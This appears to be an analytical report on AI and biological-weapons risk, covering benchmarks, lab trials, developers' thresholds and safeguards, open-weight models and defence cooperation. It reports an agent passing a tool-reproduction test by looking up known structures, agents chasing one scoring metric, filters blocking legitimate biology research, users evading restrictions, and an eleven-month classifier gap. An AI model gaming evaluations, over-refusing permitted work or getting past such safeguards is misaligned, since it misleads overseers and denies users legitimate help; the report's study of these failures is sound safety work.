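Researchers disagree about which way such tests mislead. Chan and colleagues stress that a good score does not show that a model can carry out an experiment from beginning to end. Brent and McKelvey worry instead that inadequate tests and too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Virginia, reviews how far these tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

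OpenAI has begun to test skills that matter more to a working scientist, as Turner describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). One test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure how well a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Another measures how well it invents new computational methods for biology, with separate grades for originality and accuracy.

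A model that did well on the first test could help a laboratory avoid wasted experiments, which is more useful than answering exam questions. But 21 results are too few to measure a model's skill precisely. If each prediction were a yes or no, coin tosses would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time.

### The British government's results

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, covers models released up to October 2025. By then the institute had tested more than 30 frontier systems, in biology and several other fields.

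Human experts scored 38% on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models overtook them in early 2024 and now score up to about 61%. On questions about what went wrong in a biology experiment, the experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%. Since mid-2025, models have also outperformed experts on questions that include photographs of laboratory work.

The institute also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It saw the first feasible ones in late 2024 and confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. A model writes a protocol in seconds, compared with several hours for a human expert. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for one virology procedure, compared with those who used only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

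These experts were not necessarily specialists in the task they were given. The institute recruited people with doctorates or equivalent experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. Other AI models graded the answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to check such grading. The results are good evidence that models know more than a typical well-qualified biologist across a wide range of questions, but weaker evidence that a model could teach anything to the few people who know most about a particular pathogen.

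Models were still failing at longer tasks. The institute tested them on designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists routinely use in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary information in online databases, but they had trouble producing a complete design and sometimes put the parts in the wrong order.

A failure of this kind is a bigger obstacle for a novice than for a scientist. A molecular biologist would probably notice that the parts were in the wrong order, fix the order, and keep the rest of the model's work. The institute thinks AI help might already shorten the process from weeks to days. So a model that cannot finish a task by itself can still save an expert a good deal of time.

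Some AI systems have contributed to successful experiments in real laboratories. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments and has helped junior researchers complete them successfully. They also cite three tests in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. These results show that the advice was usable, but measuring how much it added would require a comparison with similar researchers working without AI.

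### Specialised biological design models

Biologists also use AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Such tools mainly help people who already know what they want to design and can test the result. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some of them could let scientists do things that are not yet possible, whereas the usual worry about chatbots is that they lower the skill needed to do what is already possible.

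The US Defense Department sponsored a review of these tools by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science (Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). The committee behind the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came to a different conclusion about each of three possible misuses:

- **Toxins.** Existing tools could design and redesign them, but the harm would probably be local, because toxins do not spread from person to person.
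- **More harmful versions of existing pathogens.** Tools might model a few specific features, but developers lacked enough data, and the biology was too complex for reliable predictions.
- **Entirely new viruses.** No available tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

The committee added that somebody would still have to produce any design physically, and that AI did not necessarily make this easier.

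Its statement about new viruses is now partly out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that scientists at the Arc Institute in California had used an AI model called Evo to design viruses that infect only bacteria. The team tested 285 designs, and 16 (about 6%) produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus they resembled.

The result is an advance, but these viruses are among the simplest known, and scientists have studied their natural relative for almost a century. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, cautioned that the designed viruses were very similar to natural ones. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. The following month, Chan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published study in which a new human pathogen designed by AI had worked in a laboratory.

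The experiment is also an example of a tool that helps experts much more than novices. About 94% of the designs failed, and only a team with a laboratory and the right training could tell which ones worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says more generally that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and that somebody has to make and test them to find out. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University told The New York Times that scientists do not agree on how to judge the danger of such designs, asking, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

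RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 as a high concern and another 15 as needing individual review. According to Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. The ratings reflect what a tool could contribute to misuse, not whether anyone has misused it.

The National Academies recommended watching for new datasets, since a tool cannot learn what its training data does not contain. This is sensible for public research but less reassuring about states, because a government laboratory may hold unpublished experimental results and could train a model on them without outsiders noticing.

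### General models that build specialised ones

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general models and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, might run a design tool for someone who could not otherwise use it, or rebuild a tool that its maker had chosen not to release.

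*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested the second possibility. It took one function from each of three published biological tools and gave coding agents 12 hours to recreate it. The agents had suitable training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access.

All four agents matched the original on the simplest tool, at least on the chosen measure. Claude Opus 5 also matched or beat the original on the second tool, and the other three agents' best attempts reached 82% to 98% of the original's performance when they had the full paper. None clearly reproduced the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to, but its system looked up known structures instead of designing new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60% of the original's score, and its designs were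 much less varied.

An agent could score above 100% here without building a better tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute such scores to agents concentrating on the one measure that counted towards the score. They also found moderate evidence that the models had memorised parts of the two tools whose code is public. The third tool's code is not public, but that tool was also the simplest of the three.

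In SecureBio's later test, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance across these tasks. That may mean models are getting closer to handling the hardest tool, but GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcut is a reason to treat any high score on that tool with caution.

These results matter most for developers who publish a paper about a tool but withhold the tool. A well-funded state could probably already hire programmers to rebuild a simple tool, so an agent would mainly save it time and money. A small group of trained biologists without programmers might gain a tool it could not otherwise have had.

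### Five cases from Anthropic's users

Tests measure what a model can do, but not whether anyone wants to use it for dangerous work. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Who the user appeared to be | Help that Claude gave | What the safeguards blocked | What Anthropic concluded |
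|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Editing of later research documents | All requests linked to the original grant application | The research was concerning and had gone beyond a funding proposal |
| A researcher in a credible institution outside the United States | Study planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Use of stronger models for this work | The uplift was limited and mainly clerical |
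| An applicant for a grant at a state-associated disease laboratory | A complete draft of the application in about an hour | Nothing | The findings could help to weaken a virus or to make one more harmful |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme with a medical aim | Building a database and design software | Very little | The work could lead to medicines or to harmful compounds |
| A researcher in a national research programme | Computer-based research and drafting of progress reports | Very little | A filter alone cannot separate beneficial from harmful work of this kind |

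The first two cases involved dual-use research that could make a virus more dangerous, but could also help scientists develop a vaccine or recognise a natural threat early. The work in the first case was to take place at a military research institute, which made Anthropic more suspicious. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told Volz. Armed forces also study pathogens to protect their own troops, so the setting is a reason to investigate but does not show what the research was for.

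Anthropic describes the help in the second case as mainly clerical, which seems inconsistent with its own account. Claude helped design studies and decide which experiments to prioritise, which is scientific work even if a weak model does it badly. Anthropic's stronger argument is that these models could not do biology research at an expert level.

Claude contributed more in the third case, where it supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency plans. The published account does not indicate whether the application was good or received funding.

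In the last two cases, the researchers presented most of their work as a search for treatments. Anthropic had designed its safety classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the classifier let most of this research on new compounds through. In the fifth case, the researcher also told Claude to keep parts of the official progress reports vague. That could suggest a secret purpose, but scientists also hide unpublished results from competitors.

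Anthropic did not claim that any of these people intended harm. It described them as working scientists and did not name their institutions, their countries or the biological agents involved. It banned the accounts, mainly because the users were in places where it does not offer its services. Some users in the first case regained access within days.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic had picked the five cases as notable examples, so they do not represent what scientists in these countries typically do with Claude.

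### A harsher reading

Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, read Anthropic's account before publication and judged the cases much more harshly than the company did. He told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read the account early and saw it as real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

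Anthropic had made a weaker claim. It took the cases as evidence that states of concern support significant dual-use research, and that scientists involved in it routinely get around the company's restrictions to use Claude. It said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude was contributing.

Weber's description goes beyond what the cases establish, since none includes a weapon or a plan to make one. He also said Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and anyone who believes that has more reason to suspect a state-backed scientist. His conclusion therefore relies partly on intelligence about state programmes, not only on what users asked Claude to do.

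His suspicion has some historical support. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist can therefore be sincerely wrong about a project's purpose. But one could suspect almost any government laboratory on the same grounds, because innocent research and a well-hidden weapons programme would look alike in a developer's records. Evidence from outside the chat, such as who pays for the work and what the laboratory does with the results, would be much more informative.

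### How much the help is worth

The five cases show that trained scientists, some of them with state support, want to use American models for sensitive research and can get at least some help. The cases do not show how much, if at all, Claude increased anyone's ability, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without it, perhaps with another company's model.

Anthropic is less confident than it used to be that the uplift is small. It says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models. This does not show that the current models can give such help. The company is also arguing for restricting access to models' biological abilities, as it already does with some of its own. Still, its change of view fits the rise in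 scores that SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute have found independently.

How much a model helps depends largely on which part of the work it speeds up. Suppose a research project takes five years, with one year spent on reading, writing and analysis and four in the laboratory. A model that halves the desk work saves six months, and even one that does all of it instantly saves only a year. A model that helps the team choose its experiments so well that it needs only half as many saves two years of laboratory work.

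Much of the help in Anthropic's cases was of the less valuable kind, such as editing and drafting reports. The second and third cases also included advice about which experiments to do, but nobody outside those projects knows how good it was. A state that is not in a hurry may gain little from saving a few months on paperwork. It would gain far more from a model that solved a scientific problem the state's own specialists had failed to solve, but there is no public evidence that this has happened in a weapons programme.

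Researchers could measure more directly how much models help ordinary scientists by having each scientist do two similar harmless tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's two results would avoid relying on two small groups, which may be unequal from the start because experts differ so much in experience. OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4 compared separate groups of scientists, and they only answered questions, so repeating it with current models would still leave out the laboratory work. No such trial could include the staff of a secret state programme, and only an intelligence agency has much chance of discovering their methods and data.

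## Can developers' safeguards and government testing contain the risk?

A developer must decide how well to protect a new model before anyone knows how much it would help an attacker. Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release, so the largest developers have written rules that base the strength of their safeguards on the results of quicker tests.

### From a threat to a threshold

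The process starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and what they would need. One example is a small group with science degrees and little money that wants to make a known weapon. The developer then evaluates whether its AI model would help such people. If the results reach a capability threshold set in advance, the developer applies stronger safeguards.

The value of a test depends largely on how the developer represents the threat in it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Amazon to test whether AI models help people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had little training; in biology, this meant at least one college course but no completed degree. One group planned an attack on paper with ordinary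 internet search, another had an AI model, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

The model's instructions sometimes matched those of an expert teacher. But people's plans showed an improvement that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter only for radiological weapons. A developer that looked only at the model's answers could have reached a much more alarming conclusion about biology than one that looked at what people did with those answers.

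Developers have strengthened their safeguards without waiting for proof that their models help people develop biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It described this as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with a basic scientific background to develop such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer by itself. It treated the agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice to cause severe harm.

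Both companies treated their models as potentially dangerous until shown to be safe. Active Site's laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, later found no clear benefit to novices, but its results were too imprecise to have let Anthropic rule out uplift.

Crossing a threshold has rarely stopped a release. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that had crossed one if the stronger safeguards were in place and the company had checked that the model needed nothing beyond them. The thresholds mostly determine how a company releases a model, so their value depends on the safeguards they require.

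### The thresholds for Claude

Anthropic (2026) rewrote this policy in February and describes it as voluntary. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company explains in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1:

| Threshold | Who the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
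| CB-2 | A well-funded team that lacks one of the world's few leading specialists | Develop a new weapon that could cause a catastrophe |

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to users it has vetted. Version 5.2, which followed in November, is divided the same way.

Anthropic treats the 5.1 model as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Many of the tests used a version that Anthropic had trained without the usual refusals, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is.

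The company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Biology experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, and their median score was 2, which meant it saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The model made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and played down practical obstacles until somebody challenged it. People who already knew the subject were more likely to notice these problems.

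One exercise is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with somebody skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of specialist expertise. That is close to what CB-2 describes, although there were only five teams and the task was defensive and entirely on paper.

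The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had also recently changed the threshold. It used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, but now a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts to meet it. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models may give the relevant people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, which suggests they might have met the old one.

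The new wording is clearer, since under the old wording almost any useful research assistant could be said to help significantly. But a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can change it as its models get close to it. The change probably reduced protection very little, because Anthropic restricts the 5.1 model's help with dual-use research anyway. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. The reviewers expect this testing to be too shallow for stronger models, and they want Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations.

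### What the safeguards do

Anthropic uses several kinds of protection for a model it treats as having reached CB-1. It also pays outsiders to find weaknesses and has a process for fixing them quickly.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user | They cannot see a user's purpose, so they also block legitimate work |
| Account monitoring | Find a worrying pattern in requests that look harmless one by one | The user may already have received some help |
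| Protection of model weights | Prevent the theft of the trained parameters, which a thief could run without the other safeguards | A state's intelligence service is much harder to keep out than a criminal |
| Trusted access | Give vetted scientists abilities that the public cannot use | A developer can check who people are more easily than what they intend |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers learn from written rules about which subjects to allow. When a classifier detected a restricted request to Fable 5, the system passed it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, so this step limits the extra help Fable 5 could give and relies on Opus 5's own safeguards for the rest.

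Monitoring is better suited to people whose purpose becomes clear only over weeks, like some of the scientists in the five cases Anthropic published in September. It requires the company to keep records, and according to the *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, customers must by default let Anthropic hold their data for 30 days. A drug company may not want a supplier to store its unpublished research, so Anthropic plans a version that runs the checks inside the customer's own systems.

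### The cost to legitimate researchers

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology because, it said, the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers quickly objected. In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests that the system handed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

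Most of the benefit went to patients asking about symptoms or test results, to students and to doctors. Fable 5 still handed off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic conceded that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Even a very accurate filter can stop far more innocent questions than dangerous ones, because attackers are so rare. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of every million biology questions come from attackers. A filter that catches all 10 but wrongly stops 1% of the rest would block about 10,000 innocent questions, or 1,000 for each dangerous one. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave 150 for each dangerous one.

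Better filters would still block some legitimate research. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The developer therefore needs to know who is asking, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to models with looser safeguards. A scientist at a small laboratory in a poor country may find it much harder to prove where they work than one at a famous university, though their work on an outbreak could be just as urgent.

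Vetting also does little to stop a trusted person who turns out to be dangerous. Chan and colleagues single out insiders as a distinct risk because verification and monitoring are less effective against them. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the sender would have passed most checks on employment and qualifications.

Nobody seems to have measured how much useful research these safeguards prevent. Without that figure, a developer can count the requests it blocks but cannot compare the research lost with the harm avoided.

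### Eleven months without a filter

Safeguards also work only if they are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company introduced stronger protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. Outside firms had vetted these people, in many cases poorly.

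Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

How the safeguards failed matters more than the apparent lack of harm. Developers use several layers of protection so that an attacker has to get past all of them. If a filter stopped 90% of attempts and monitoring independently caught 90% of the rest, only 1% would succeed unnoticed. The two layers looked independent on the contractor platforms, but the same setting turned off both the filter and the records that reviewers would have needed, so a calculation like this one would have greatly underestimated the risk.

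In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company has since raised that rating to low. It also said that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

The public knows about this failure because Anthropic published it. The Next Web noted that no rival had disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean the others had no such gap, had not looked for one, or had kept quiet. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can order an outside review of its risk reports but had not done so.

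### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot filter requests, monitor accounts or withdraw access. Protecting the weights from theft also doesn't help once the developer has published them.

Developers have good reasons to publish a model in this way. A hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company, researchers can examine how it works, and no supplier can cut off their access. But the developer has to build any protection into the model itself, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

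Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives evidence of how well such training works. Reflection, an American start-up that also supplies the Pentagon, released Beam in November as its first open-weight model. The company gave Beam and 12 other open models 398 biological requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse when they come from the general public. Beam refused 64.6% of them, the second-highest rate. Ten of the other models refused 35.9% or fewer. Beam also answered 97.2% of harmless biology questions, so its refusals hinder legitimate users very little.

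Even so, Beam answered more than a third of the requests it should have refused, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Leaving material out of the training data also gives only partial protection. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers restored a modest part of an ability that a biological model's developers had tried to exclude.

All 13 open models also scored well above the median expert on a test of knowledge about practical work with human pathogens, with scores ranging from 48.3% to 61% and Beam scoring highest. A closed model's safeguards can therefore prevent only the help it could give beyond what these models offer, and that amount shrinks each time a better open model appears.

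### The Beam trial and marginal risk

To decide whether publishing Beam would be dangerous, Reflection assessed its marginal risk, meaning the risk its release would add to what other available tools already make possible. It compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open model that people could already download.

Twenty people completed the trial. None had studied science or technology or had more than an undergraduate education. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that caused a past pandemic, with only the model to help them. An expert graded the plans against 14 indicators. The experts who designed the marking scheme left out several important indicators so that the scheme itself would not be dangerous.

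| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |

The difference in averages comes almost entirely from one Kimi user, who scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Only three people in the trial scored any points. If the models were equally helpful, at least two of those three would be in the Kimi group half the time by chance.

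Reflection acknowledges most of the trial's weaknesses. The sample was small, the difference was not statistically significant, and the task covered only one pathogen. Nobody did laboratory work, so the trial could not test practical skill, access to materials or whether a plan would succeed. The company treats the result as one piece of evidence among several and has begun laboratory trials for stronger models.

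It nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this because no group used only the internet. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about 45%. The task may also have been too hard to complete in five hours, in which case nearly everyone would score zero even with a model that could help them over several weeks. The trial gives some reason to think Beam is no more dangerous than Kimi K3, and Reflection's other tests support that more strongly.

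Marginal risk is the right test for a single release. If Beam helps an attacker no more than Kimi K3 does, withholding it would protect nobody and deprive honest users of a model that refuses dangerous requests more often.

The objection is that each release can look harmless compared with the last one. If each new open model raised a novice's chance of success by 5% relative to its predecessor, no trial of 20 people could detect the change, and every developer could truthfully report finding no material increase. After 20 releases, the chance would be more than two and a half times as high as at the start. The next developer will compare its model with the tools already available, which now include Beam.

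Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI. Anthropic's February report instead assesses both marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk, the danger there would be if every developer had similar models and precautions. A company that reports both can't excuse its own contribution to the risk by pointing to other developers' contributions.

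### What governments can add

Government testers do not depend on a model's sales, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons. They can also test competing companies' models in the same way. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, among the outside organisations that have tested the company's models. This testing relies largely on developers' cooperation. Testing an open-weight model is also much less useful after its release, because nobody can take the model back.

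Anthropic kept working with other parts of the American government after the Pentagon's designation of the company in March 2026. In June it released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with the U.S. government", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Export controls later interrupted access to the model, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations only after officials approved. The company also says it passed intelligence from its misuse investigations to authorities where appropriate. These contacts make it plausible, but do not establish, that civilian testing for biological risk also continued.

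Anthropic is also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government is due to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

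An auditor could be most useful for failures like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, since checking whether a filter is running requires access and persistence more than expertise in biology. The timetable is awkward because companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The six companies are all American and don't include Reflection or Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, so the audits can do little about open models from other developers.

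Governments can also act outside AI. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialised suppliers, many of which check whether an order matches a known danger and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point, because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical substance. Screening works the same way whether the customer used Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook, which makes it especially valuable against the misuse of open-weight models.

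Screening protects the public only where suppliers carry it out, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design is straining existing methods. Developers have begun to test whether their models could help someone get past screening. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria in only one of ten cases. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work in reality.

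### How much safeguards might be worth

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, surveyed specialists in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked them to estimate the yearly risk of a major epidemic caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models came to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. With such models, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept them closed and well protected and governments made DNA screening compulsory.

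On these figures, AI multiplies the risk by five, and the safeguards remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that it adds, or about 92%. A yearly risk of 1.5% amounts to a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, because the chance of avoiding one for ten years in a row is 0.985 to the tenth power, or about 86%.

| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the advance in AI | 0.3% | 3.0% |
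| With the advance, without the added safeguards | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| With the advance and the added safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The ten-year figures are based on the assumption that the risk is constant and independent from year to year. The yearly figures are judgements about events that have hardly ever happened, so comparing them is more informative than any single number. Most of the specialists had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but SecureBio's tests suggested that a model had reached it by spring 2025.

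The estimate of 0.4% also assumes closed models and working safeguards, but open models now outscore most specialists on practical questions about pathogens, and Anthropic's safeguards were partly switched off for eleven months. If these weaknesses halved the benefit of the whole package, the yearly risk would be 0.95%, and the risk over ten years would be about 9%. DNA screening would then have to provide more of the protection, because it is the only part of the package that does not depend on who controls the model.

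## Does work with defence agencies lower or raise the biological risk?

Safeguards and DNA screening will not stop every attempt, so governments also have to notice outbreaks early, treat people and find out who was responsible. AI developers can help with all three. But much of this work is done in or near agencies that study biological weapons, and the largest known secret programme to develop such weapons belonged to a state.

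### Deterrence by resilience

Governments usually try to deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack likely to fail. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) argues that biological weapons are harder to deter because an attacker can hide weapons work inside legitimate science, the effects may be slow or ambiguous, and investigators may struggle to identify the culprit. After a workshop, CGSR, a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also concluded that the usual means of deterrence would not suit biological attacks (CGSR, 2026).

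*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes making the United States so good at withstanding outbreaks that an adversary doubts an attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, led the project. The report's recommendations cover prevention, early detection, treatment, recovery and attribution, which means working out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from.

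An example with invented numbers shows why the report combines these measures. A hostile state would gain 100 points from an outbreak that cripples its enemy, and lose 200 if the enemy proved it was responsible. With a 60% chance of success and a 20% chance of exposure, the attack is worth 20 points on average. That value would fall to zero if better vaccines cut the chance of success to 40%, or if better forensic work raised the chance of exposure to 30%. With both measures, the attack would be worth −20 points, and a rational government would not attempt it.

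A terrorist group that wants mass death and does not fear retaliation loses nothing by being exposed. In the same example, it would still value the attack at 40 points after both improvements, so they would not deter it. The improvements would still make a successful attack less likely, so resilience is worth having even where deterrence fails.

Early detection matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, a health agency that notices an outbreak 15 days sooner would face an eighth as many cases. The Belfer Center wants a national system that monitors wastewater and reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing only for known pathogens. AI could help pick out anything unusual. The system would also catch natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if nobody ever attacked.

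### MI5's warning

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). MI5 had already caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

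According to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), McCallum said AI's potential to help make biological weapons had not yet been realised. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might become more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around the technology.

The warning is somewhat credible because MI5 sees intelligence that companies do not and has no AI model to sell. But McCallum was describing a possibility, and the published accounts of his speech contain no case of terrorists using AI for biological work. His reference to unsophisticated attackers also goes further than the laboratory evidence, which has not yet shown that AI clearly helps novices.

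His speech supports regulation and closer contact between developers and security services. It is not an argument for supplying the armed forces, because MI5 is a civilian agency and its concern was terrorism.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Cooperation has gone furthest in assessing threats. MI5 now has an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute and other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). In the United States, Los Alamos staff have tested an OpenAI model with volunteers in a laboratory. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration also built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, a precedent for using classified government knowledge to improve a company's safeguards.

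Developers also share what they learn about misuse. In its September account of a Russian espionage operation, Anthropic named the malicious software so that other companies could look for it. Sharing is harder in biology because details that would help a defender might also help an attacker. Anthropic published far less detail about its five biology cases, and the public doesn't know whether any government acted on them.

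Medical work is mostly at an earlier stage. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories, and it listed treating disease and detecting biological threats among the intended uses. The installation is not evidence that any vaccine has been developed faster.

Several larger plans have yet to be carried out. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for biological defence, spoke at the launch of a framework for deterring biological weapons (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense added AI as the sixteenth item on its list of technology priorities.

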